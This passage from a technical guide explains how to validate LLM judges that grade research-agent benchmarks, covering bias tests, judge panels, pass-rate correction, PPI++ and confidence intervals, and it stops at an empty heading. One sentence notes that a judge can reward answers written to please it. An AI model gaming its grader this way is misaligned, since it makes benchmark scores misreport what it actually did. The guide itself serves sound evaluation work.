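Before paying any experts, a builder can submit the reference as if it were an agent's answer. It should get full marks, and any shortfall must come from the grader or the scoring rule. A few variations make the test more informative. For the invented drug study, they could be:

| Test answer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The reference, word for word | Full marks |
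| The reference in different words | Full marks |
| The reference, but with macrophages increasing | Three facts right and one contradicted |
| The reference answer to an unrelated question | No credit |

The test is especially useful for DiscoveryBench because the benchmark's formula multiplies three components, so small errors compound. If the judge loses 5% on each component, by splitting the same text differently on each side or failing to pair identical contexts, the reference scores only about 86 out of 100 (0.95³ × 100).

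If the judge gives a perfect answer only 86, GenoMAS's average of 29.4 on the harder biology tasks would be 34% of that ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling is only a rough adjustment, because the judge may deduct more from a correct answer in an agent's own words than from a copy of the reference.

On HeurekaBench, the evidence rule would limit the score of any reference without figures, so the builder would first have to add figures from the reproduced analysis.

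Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because even a program that compares strings would give an exact copy full marks. Paraphrases and answers that reverse the direction of a finding are closer to what the judge has to handle, but they still don't cover the vague, partial and unexpected answers that agents write.

### Grading the same answer again

A language model can give the same answer different grades. A builder can measure this variation by saving a set of answers and having the judge grade each one several times with the same prompt and settings. Rerunning the agent doesn't isolate the judge's variation, because the agent produces a new answer each time. For example, the spread of 0.02 to 0.06 between repeated runs of Biomni on HeurekaBench combines variation in the agent's work with variation in the judge's grading.

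Nagl and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade each model-written law exam three times. The scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 3.45 points out of 100. The human reviewers' range of 23.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14, assuming their scores roughly follow a bell curve. The judge is therefore much more consistent with itself than the reviewers are with each other. No reviewer was asked to grade the same exam twice, so this comparison doesn't show whether the judge is more consistent than a single reviewer would be.

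A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Hughes and Alexander's two judges each gave steady totals, but the totals differed, so they can't both be accurate. Repeated grading can't detect a bias, because the error is the same each time.

Inconsistency limits a judge's accuracy. If two gradings of the same answer give the same pass-or-fail result 90% of the time, the judge can agree with a fixed set of expert labels on at most about 95% of answers. If the inconsistency is concentrated in a few answers that the judge decides almost at random, the limit is closer to 90%.

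Averaging several gradings reduces this noise. Liu and colleagues averaged three judge runs for their DiscoveryBench scores. Averaging three gradings would reduce the law judge's random error for one answer from a standard deviation of 3.45 points to about 2. In a benchmark with hundreds of questions, most of this error averages out across the questions, so money is usually better spent on adding questions. Repeated grading is more worthwhile in a small test, such as Liu and colleagues' test of 11 questions.

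If the judge stores a label for each fact, repeated grading also shows where the instructions are unclear. When the label for the hedged collagen claim switches between "present" and "partial" but the other three labels stay the same, the builder knows which rule to rewrite and which answers to show the experts first.

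## Biases of judges and how to measure them

A judge's mistakes are random if they are as likely to help one agent as another. They are biased if they depend on something other than whether the answer is right, such as its length or the model that wrote it. Random mistakes mostly cancel out. If a judge's score for a single answer is typically off by 10 points in either direction, the average over 400 questions will typically be off by only about half a point (10/√400). Adding questions does not reduce a bias. Suppose agent A deserves 60 and agent B deserves 57, but B writes longer answers and the judge adds 5 points for length. B will score 62 and rank above A. A bias that affects every agent equally is less harmful, because it changes the scores but not the order.

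In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-grade 4,000 votes on nine models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. More data wouldn't necessarily have helped the worse judges. Voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs of models. With 25 verdicts per pair, two judges reliably reproduced that preference on 22 of them. The other three judges failed on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. However, votes measure what people like, so a judge that disagrees with them isn't always wrong.

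Rerunning a judge helps separate bias from noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Gemini 2.5 Flash in all ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked them the other way in nine of ten. Because the two judges disagreed so consistently, at least one of them is probably biased. A Gemini judge reversed its order for two Llama models in four of ten runs, which looks more like noise.

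### Changing one thing at a time

To measure a bias, a builder can take about 50 answers and make a copy of each that has the same facts but differs in one property, such as length. The judge grades both versions in separate calls, and the average difference in score is the bias. The judge should also grade the unedited answers twice, to show how much scores vary by chance. Answers from the middle of the scale work best, because an answer with full marks can't score any higher.

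People should check that the edits used to test for a bias haven't made the answers better or worse. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer-science graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals, and three of them rated each pair. Only two of the seven biases in that study needed this check, because the tests for the other five only added notes or citation markers to the original text.

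A judge that gives every answer the same score would pass all these tests, so the builder also needs edits that should lower the score. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses simple ones, such as changing numbers, deleting names and cutting off the end of an answer. Another edit repeats some of the sentences, which makes the answer longer but worse, so a judge that raises the score is rewarding length.

### Length and formatting

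Longer answers are often more complete, so a model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but not really better. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a format with headings, bullet points and bold text. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it picks the other one.

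| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for short answers is based on only six pairs, so it could be due to chance. The preference for Markdown is much clearer. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong preference chose it 73% to 97% of the time. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, all five judges usually chose the complete version, so their choices didn't depend only on length.

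These models, released in 2024 and 2025, were comparing two answers side by side. A judge that checks one answer against a reference has more information and may be less sensitive to appearance. Still, converting every answer to plain text before grading takes almost no effort and removes most formatting differences.

A test for length bias compares a judge's scores for an answer and for a longer copy that contains no more evidence. The copy can repeat the conclusion in other words, which shouldn't raise the score. Adding "from 18% to 7%" to the invented answer about macrophages wouldn't test for length bias, because figures from the dataset should raise the score under HeurekaBench's rules.

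Length can also make a judge less accurate without making it more generous. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided the outputs in each of six datasets into four groups by length. Judges did worse on longer outputs in some datasets but not others, so a builder can't assume short answers are easier to grade.

### Confident and hedged wording

A judge may take "appears to" or "probably" as a sign that the agent doesn't know the answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, by some of the same researchers, that found a bias against answers with such expressions.

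*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives examples from job interviews. In one, an imaginary candidate was asked how they handle feedback from teammates and replied, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." Llama-3.1-8B gave this answer the lowest score, 1, for lack of detail. The paper suggests that "I try to" may have counted against the candidate, but the answer does lack detail, so the example is weak evidence of a bias against hedging.

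A cleaner test keeps the figures and changes only how confidently the claim is worded. For the invented study, one version could be "endothelial cells rise from 9% to 14%" and the other "endothelial cells appear to rise from 9% to 14%". A lower score for the second version is correct under HeurekaBench's rubric, which marks down hedged claims, but a bias under a rubric that gives full credit to any claim with evidence. Adding "clearly" to some false claims is also useful, because a judge that rewards confidence may start to accept them.

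### The judge's own model family

Judges sometimes favour text from their own model or related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) mentions, in its summary of earlier work, that this may be because the text is more familiar to them. The preference is hard to measure by comparing the scores one judge gives to different models, because the related models may write better answers. Most studies therefore compare how different judges score the same answers.

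Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, did this in October 2026 for a system that writes research proposals. They measured each judge's excess self-preference:

excess = (judge's score − other judges' average, for systems from its own family) − (the same difference averaged over all systems)

The second term corrects for judges that are generous or strict with all systems. Suppose a judge gives its own family's systems an average of 74 and the other judges give them 66, a difference of 8. If the judge's scores across all systems average 5 points higher than the other judges' scores, the excess is 3. This slightly understates the preference, because the average over all systems includes the judge's own family. If that family accounts for two of ten systems, the actual preference is 3.75 (3 divided by 0.8).

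The choice of judge mattered because Qwen3.6-27B both ran the main system and graded it. Among the five judges compared, Qwen's excess self-preference was negligible and lower than Claude Opus 4.8's. In a blind comparison on 50 papers, people also preferred the system's proposals to those of every competing system on the same model except one, where the difference wasn't significant. The self-preference measure still depends on the other judges, so if they all disliked Qwen's style, a fair Qwen judge would appear to favour its own model family.

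Other studies found larger effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to 620 medical questions, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked the same answers, so hiding the names didn't eliminate the bias. Each judge's family included the judge itself, so the result doesn't show whether judges also favour other models in their family.

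*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separately measured judges' bias toward related models, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge over-credits them. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5's ratio was 11.91. Llama Maverick's was 1.20 there but 0.72 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, so a judge that seems fair on one task may be unfair on another.

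To test whether a judge favors models from its own family, DeShong and colleagues compare it with a control judge from another family. If the suspected judge prefers a model from its own family by 6 points and the control judge prefers the same model by 4, the 2-point difference suggests bias only if its confidence interval excludes zero. None of their five judges met this criterion. A builder can also have models from two families rewrite the same answers without changing the facts, then check whether each judge prefers its own family's wording.

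### Correct answers that don't look like the reference

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that reference-based graders can reject correct answers that are less specific than the reference or cover only part of the question. But judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference, so removing it isn't a solution.

A builder can test whether a judge is too strict by writing the same fact at several levels of detail, for example that endothelial cells "rise from 9% to 14%", "rise" or "change". The scoring rule should specify in advance how much credit each version gets. If the rule gives "rise" full marks but the judge fails it, the judge is too strict.

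Judges can also reject answers that are more cautious than the reference. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, studied two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Sixty-one problems had originally come with an image, and in 28 cases GPT-5 correctly replied that it couldn't solve the problem without the missing information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A judge could similarly reject a research agent's correct report that a dataset can't answer the question.

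Some judges mark answers wrong for not matching the reference's exact form. For one problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, which is equal (both give 4 when n is 3). Omni-Judge marked it wrong, partly because the reference didn't contain a rounding function. Another problem asked for a proof, and the reference was "Proven: such a circle S exists." GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof, but Omni-Judge marked that wrong too.

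In biology, a judge might fail "insulin-like growth factor 1" because the reference says "IGF1", or fail a correct result because the agent used a different statistical test. A builder can test for this by replacing names with synonyms, changing "falls from 18% to 7%" to "is 11 percentage points lower", or naming another valid method while keeping the result the same.

### When the agent is better than the judge

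Omni-Judge, a small model trained to grade Omni-MATH, made many of its mistakes because it couldn't tell that two expressions were equivalent. The models it now grades are much better at mathematics. Ballon and colleagues removed problems that were unsuitable for this kind of grading, then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade five models on the remaining 4,181. The judges ranked the models differently, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

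To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They set aside 14 cases in which the problem or reference was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. The judges disagreed on only 8% of all GPT-5's answers, so the audit implies that Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of them, plus any that both judges misgraded.

Even 7% matters when the best models are a few points apart, particularly if it affects some models more than others. Suppose two agents are right 90% and 95% of the time, but the better one states its answers in less familiar forms. If the judge rejects 5% of the first agent's right answers and 12% of the second's, their scores will be 85.5% and 83.6%, so the worse agent will score higher. The difference between two judges similarly varied by model on Omni-MATH. Omni-Judge gave one model a score 3.3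 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points lower on the hardest. It gave two other models slightly higher scores than GPT-5 mini did on the hardest problems.

A judge can become outdated as agents improve. In 2024, *Omni-MATH* reported that Omni-Judge ranked models in the same order as GPT-4o, and treated this as evidence that Omni-Judge was good enough. The builder should repeat this comparison whenever much stronger agents appear. Ballon and colleagues' method saves experts time by having them review only disagreements between the judge and a stronger model, but it misses any mistakes the two share.

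The newest or largest model isn't necessarily the best judge. In Han and Kim's study, the cheap models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with voters more closely than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

### When the reference contradicts the judge's knowledge

A judge should compare the answer with the reference, but it may also rely on what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this by changing the references in four sets of factual questions. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person. They also wrote an answer to match each version of the reference. The judge should accept an answer that matches the reference it is given and reject one that doesn't, even if the reference is false.

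For the invented study, the test would have four cases:

| Reference | Agent's answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Macrophages decrease | Macrophages decrease | Match |
| Macrophages decrease | Macrophages increase | Contradiction |
| Macrophages increase (altered) | Macrophages increase | Match |
| Macrophages increase (altered) | Macrophages decrease | Contradiction |

Most of the 13 judges did well with the original references and much worse with the altered ones. The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows accuracy before and after the change, both for replacements drawn at random from other questions and for plausible replacements.

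| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with the altered references. Llama-3.3-70B scored lower, so it must have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference, presumably because they were true.

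The drop almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, which suggests that the conflict with the judge's knowledge caused the drop, not the replacement itself. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to have weaker expectations.

HeurekaBench uses GPT-4o as its judge and favours unexpected findings, so an agent that correctly reports a surprising result might lose credit because the result conflicts with textbook biology. The effect is probably smaller than on SciQ, since a model is less likely to have firm expectations about a specialised finding from 2024 or 2025. Testing the judge with reversed findings would show how large the effect is.

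GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, so choosing a better judge may largely solve the problem. Prompting helped less. With random replacements on SciQ, firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did help with plausible replacements.

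A judge that follows the reference closely will also repeat its mistakes. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but others work too, including 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 gave a more general answer that Ballon and colleagues found to be correct, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct.

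### Do the remedies work?

**Listing the reference facts first**, as HeurekaBench's prompt requires, makes the judge less likely to grade on a general impression. The evidence that this reduces bias is indirect. Soumik tested a prompt that asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and ran it twice with the answers in opposite orders. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. The prompt didn't ask the judge to list facts from a reference, and swapping the order doesn't apply when the judge grades one answer at a time.

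**Grading one criterion per call** should stop a judge's opinion of one fact from influencing its verdict on the next. Judges do tend to agree on narrow criteria. In *OmniVChat* (2026), pairs of judges grading the same replies from an audio-visual assistant gave the same verdict on 87.8% to 96.5% of criteria. Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, or that separate calls work better than one long one. GPT-5's ratio of 11.91 shows that rubrics also don't remove family preference. To find out whether the extra calls are worth paying for, a builder can grade the same 100 answers both ways and have an expert decide which verdict is right where they differ.

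**A judge from another model family** avoids direct self-preference but isn't necessarily neutral. Han and Kim found that, compared with human voters, GPT-6 Luna didn't favour OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder on Anthropic's models. If a benchmark covers all the main model families, there may be no outside judge. It is more useful to measure each judge's preferences and report whether the ranking changes with the judge.

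**Tools for checking numbers** aren't swayed by how confident or well formatted an answer is, because they only compare the figures. A program could also have shown that the two Omni-MATH formulas matched by trying several values of n. DeShong and colleagues recommend giving such checks to code instead of a judge, though they don't measure how much this improves grading. Code can't check a claim that has no number or formula, and someone still has to set the tolerance.

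Like any grader, a judge can also reward answers written to please it, and none of these remedies fully prevents that.

#### Panels of judges

Using several judges might cancel out their biases. Panigrahi and colleagues compared three judges on HeurekaBench, and all three ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first, GPT-OSS-120B second and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B third. Three judges ranking these models at random would all agree only one time in 36.

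The judges from OpenAI and Google also put Claude Sonnet 4 first, which is fairly good evidence that family preference doesn't explain its lead. It doesn't rule out a bias that all three judges share. If Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the longest or best-formatted answers and all three judges gave higher grades to such answers, they would have produced the same ranking. To check, the researchers could rewrite the three models' answers in the same style and at a similar length, then have the judges grade them again.

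Judges share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, although less than one item in the whole set of about 1,000 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The paper estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 is equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 (1/0.391). About half of the labels in the panel's unanimous mistakes were "contradiction". A panel with the same tendency would penalise research agents for contradicting the reference when they had not.

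*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones because they shared errors. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't remove these shared errors.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges correlated at 0.78 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.89 for each of the two best judges. Those two judges agreed on all 23 pairs of models where the voters' preference was statistically significant, including one pair that both got wrong. Requiring either of them to agree with the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, filtered out most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion for only eight pairs.

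A panel of judges is most useful for finding answers that an expert should check. When the judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The expert should also check some of the answers they agree on, because judges that share a bias can agree on a wrong grade.

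## From judge scores to a reported result

The share of answers that a judge passes usually differs from the share that are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw pass rate is commonly reported without a margin of error. If experts have also graded some of the answers, a builder can use those grades to correct the pass rate and estimate its uncertainty.

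### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge passes some right answers and, by mistake, some wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

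Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) contains the figures needed for a worked example. The researchers had GPT-4o answer questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency, then grade its own answers against the agency's official replies. Two of the researchers also graded the answers.

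| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Sensitivity is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and specificity is 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. If this judge passed 50% of another set of answers, the corrected rate would be (0.50 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or about 57%.

The same calculation changes Chae and colleagues' main results for GPT-4o. The judge passed 59% of GPT-4o's answers when the model had the relevant legal documents and 44% when the model had to rely on a search tool. The corrected rates are about 68% and 50%, so the gap grows from 15 to 18 percentage points. This assumes the judge made mistakes at the same rates in both conditions.

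The correction can also lower a score. This judge understates the accuracy of any agent that is right more than about 18% of the time, because it rejects many right answers. Below that level, it overstates accuracy, because it accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. An agent that was always wrong would still score 3% before correction.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is right. The legal judge's J is 0.82, so a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as 8.2 points. Wrong reference answers also shrink gaps, but this formula can't correct for that shrinkage if the experts graded against the same references.

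The corrected rate is unreliable when J is low. The imaginary judge that passed 5 of 10 right answers and 10 of 90 wrong ones has a J of only 0.39, so the correction multiplies any error in its observed rate by 2.6. If it passed 8% of an agent's answers, the formula would give a true rate of −8%. Lee and colleagues replace negative rates with zero, but a better judge would be more useful.

### How many expert grades?

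The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has graded a limited number of answers and the experts have measured its error rates on a limited number too. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

Suppose the judge passes 200 of an agent's 400 answers, and experts have graded another 100 answers with the same proportions as the legal table. The corrected estimate of the true rate is 57%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 66%. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would be narrower, from 45% to 55%, but would not contain the corrected estimate. Having the judge grade more answers would narrow the corrected interval only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be about 8 points either way, all of it from the uncertainty in the 100 expert grades.

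The extra expert grades should go where the uncertainty is greatest. When an agent is usually right, the greatest uncertainty tends to be in the judge's sensitivity, which can be measured only on right answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, to decide how many more of each the experts should grade.

If the 100 expert-graded answers came from the agent being tested, the builder could report the experts' pass rate. That rate would also have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judge and the correction would add nothing. The correction saves work mainly when a builder measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for many agents.

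### When error rates differ between agents

Reusing the error rates is safe only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every agent's answers. Chae and colleagues found that most of the right answers their judge rejected gave more detail than a short reference answer. An agent that writes more detailed answers could therefore have more of its right answers rejected.

Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time and agent B 64%. The judge's specificity is 0.97 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. It therefore passes 52% of A's answers and 49% of B's. If the builder corrects both pass rates using the sensitivity and specificity measured on A, the estimated accuracies are 60% for A and 56% for B. B still ranks below A, and the correction has widened the gap from about 3 points to about 4.

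Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges graded answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
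| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In biology, one comparison that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded a tie, so readers would have had no sign of the error. In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one when the difference in J was large enough.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero, but warns that a difference consistent with zero isn't enough to justify sharing the rates. One reason is that a judge can have the same J on two agents but very different error rates. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one agent, and 0.7 and 0.9 on another, has a J of 0.6 on both. If the second agent is right half the time, correcting its score with the first agent's rates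 gives an accuracy of 17%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity directly is therefore better. Either check requires expert grades for every agent, which uses up much of the saving.

### Prediction-powered inference

If experts have to grade some of each agent's answers anyway, prediction-powered inference makes better use of their work. The judge grades all the agent's answers, and experts grade a random sample. A refined version called PPI++ combines the grades as follows:

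estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose an agent answers 500 questions. Experts grade a random 100 of the answers and pass 58. The judge passes 50 of the same 100 and 47% of the other 400. The judge is stricter than the experts, but that doesn't matter here, because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two pass rates. That difference suggests the agent did slightly worse on the other 400 questions than on the sample. With λ at 1, the estimate is 58% + (47% − 50%), or 55%.

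The weight λ controls how much the judge's grades count. When λ is 0, the estimate is just the experts' pass rate. PPI++ sets λ to the value that gives the least uncertainty. For a judge with the legal judge's error rates, λ would be about 0.64 and the estimate would be 56%, with a margin of about 7 points, compared with 10 for the expert grades alone. Without the judge, experts would have to grade about 210 answers to get the same margin.

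A poor judge does less harm under PPI++ than under the first correction, because λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies more on the experts. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals contained the true difference between two models about 95% of the time, as they should, even when the judge was poor. PPI++ also works for average scores on a five-point scale and for F1, whereas the first correction needs a pass-or-fail grade or a more complicated formula.

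Its main weakness is that the expert-graded sample has to represent the rest of the answers. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if it doesn't, for example when the experts graded only the easier questions. A sample spread evenly over the judge's score levels isn't representative either, so the builder would have to reweight it before using it for either method.

PPI++ with a random sample of each agent's answers is usually safer for comparing a few agents. The first correction suits a long-running benchmark whose judge has had similar error rates on many agents.

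### Questions, runs and judge calls

An agent's average score would be uncertain even with a perfect judge, because it depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include and how each run went. Any variation in the judge's grading adds to that uncertainty.

HeurekaBench's published margins measure only how much an agent's average score changes between repeated runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent Biomni averaged 2.08 out of 5, with a spread of 0.05 over three runs. All three runs used the same 50 questions, so the spread doesn't show how much the average might change with 50 other questions of the same kind.

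Other figures from Panigrahi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the mean score's standard error. In one run, 30 answers averaged 1.32, 16 averaged 2.79 and four averaged 4.55, so the standard deviation across questions was at least 1.0. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.14, or a 95% margin of about 0.28, which is more than five times the published spread.

More runs would barely reduce this margin. The average has a spread of 0.05 across runs, so rerunning the agent typically changes the score on one question by about 0.35 (0.05 × √50), including any change in the judge's grading. Having the agent attempt each question three times would reduce the margin from 0.28 to about 0.27, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 0.20.

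The smaller margin is still right for a narrower purpose, such as checking whether a new version of an agent does better on exactly these 50 questions. A report should make clear which margin it gives.

#### Questions from the same paper

The margin of 0.28 holds only if the questions are independent, but HeurekaBench's 50 open questions come from only 12 papers, and 11 of the questions come from a single study of ageing muscle. If an agent misreads that study's dataset, it may get many of those 11 wrong.

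The effect depends on r, the correlation between scores on questions from the same paper:

effective questions = N / (1 + r × (M − 1))

N is the number of questions. M is the sum of the squares of each paper's question count, divided by N. For HeurekaBench, the squares add up to 304, so M is 304/50, or about 6.1. If every question came from a different paper, M would be 1 and the effective number of questions would equal N.

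| Correlation within a paper | Effective questions | 95% margin on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.52 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the questions provide only as much information as half as many independent questions. Biomni's measured average is 2.08, but its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. That range should probably be a little wider, because 12 papers are too few for the usual formula to be accurate.

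A builder can avoid estimating r by using a bootstrap. A program draws 12 papers at random, allowing repeats, and averages the scores on all their questions. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. The program should draw whole papers, because drawing single questions would treat them as independent again.

These calculations also suggest that adding ten questions from ten new papers to a benchmark provides more information than adding ten from a paper it already uses, although each new paper takes much more work to reproduce.

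### Comparing agents

When two agents answer the same questions, a builder should compare their scores question by question. Hard questions lower both agents' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect.

*TruthInsightBench* did this for its four agents, whose averages were within two points of each other. Claude Code had the highest average and DeepSeek Harness the lowest. Claude Code scored higher than DeepSeek Harness on 25 of the 40 tasks and lower on the other 15. The paper used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one agent. For this pair, p was 0.118, meaning that if the agents were equally good, differences at least this uneven would appear about 12% of the time. The evidence of a difference was even weaker for the other five pairs, so the results don't support a ranking.

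A non-significant test doesn't prove that the agents are equal. To test for equivalence, *TruthInsightBench* chose in advance to treat a gap of less than 4 points as unimportant, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. They did for all six pairs, but only narrowly for Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, where the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.06 to 3.79 points. Someone who cares about a difference of 3 points can't treat those two as equivalent.

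Based on the interval, a benchmark would need roughly 120 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.9 points, the gap observed between these two agents. The four agents ran only once on each task, so it is unclear how much their scores would change on a second attempt.

For pass-or-fail grades, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which ignores questions that both agents passed or both failed. Liu and colleagues used it to evaluate GenoMAS on 27 tasks from ScienceAgentBench. GenoMAS solved 17, compared with 12 for a self-debugging agent from a public leaderboard and 10 for a model that wrote its code in one go. The lead of five tasks wasn't significant (p = 0.227), but the lead of seven was (p = 0.039). These p-values imply that GenoMAS solved eight tasks that the leaderboard agent failed, and the leaderboard agent solved three that GenoMAS failed. For GenoMAS and the one-go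 model, those counts were eight and one. With only 27 tasks, a lead of five, or 18.5 percentage points, can be due to chance.

Testing more pairs of agents makes a false positive more likely. Four agents make six pairs, and ten make 45. If all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 tests would still give a p-value below 0.05, so the builder should use a stricter threshold when testing many pairs.

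### Replaced judges

Paired tests work only if the same judge graded both agents in the same way, which is hard to ensure over several years. Published DiscoveryBench scores already come from at least three judge models. A company can withdraw a model at any time, and then nobody can grade new answers with it.

A new judge can change the score of an agent that hasn't changed. Suppose an agent is right 57% of the time. The legal judge would pass 50% of its answers, while a more lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would pass 64%. The 14-point difference would look like an improvement in the agent. If experts had measured both judges' error rates on this agent's answers, correcting for them would bring both scores to 57%.

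The simplest solution is to grade everything again. Liu and colleagues ran the competing DiscoveryBench agents themselves and had one judge grade all the answers. So GenoMAS's score can be compared with the others in that experiment, but not with the 2024 scores, which came from another judge and a different set of questions.

If the builder has kept old agents' answers, it can regrade them without rerunning the agents. Suppose an old agent scored 25 in 2024, and a new judge gives the same answers 31. If a new agent scores 34 with that judge, its lead is 3 points, not 9. The builder shouldn't add 6 points to every old score, because judges can differ more on some agents' answers than on others. An open-weight judge makes it easier to compare old and new agents because anyone can keep a copy, but it may become too weak to grade newer agents accurately.

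### What a report should state

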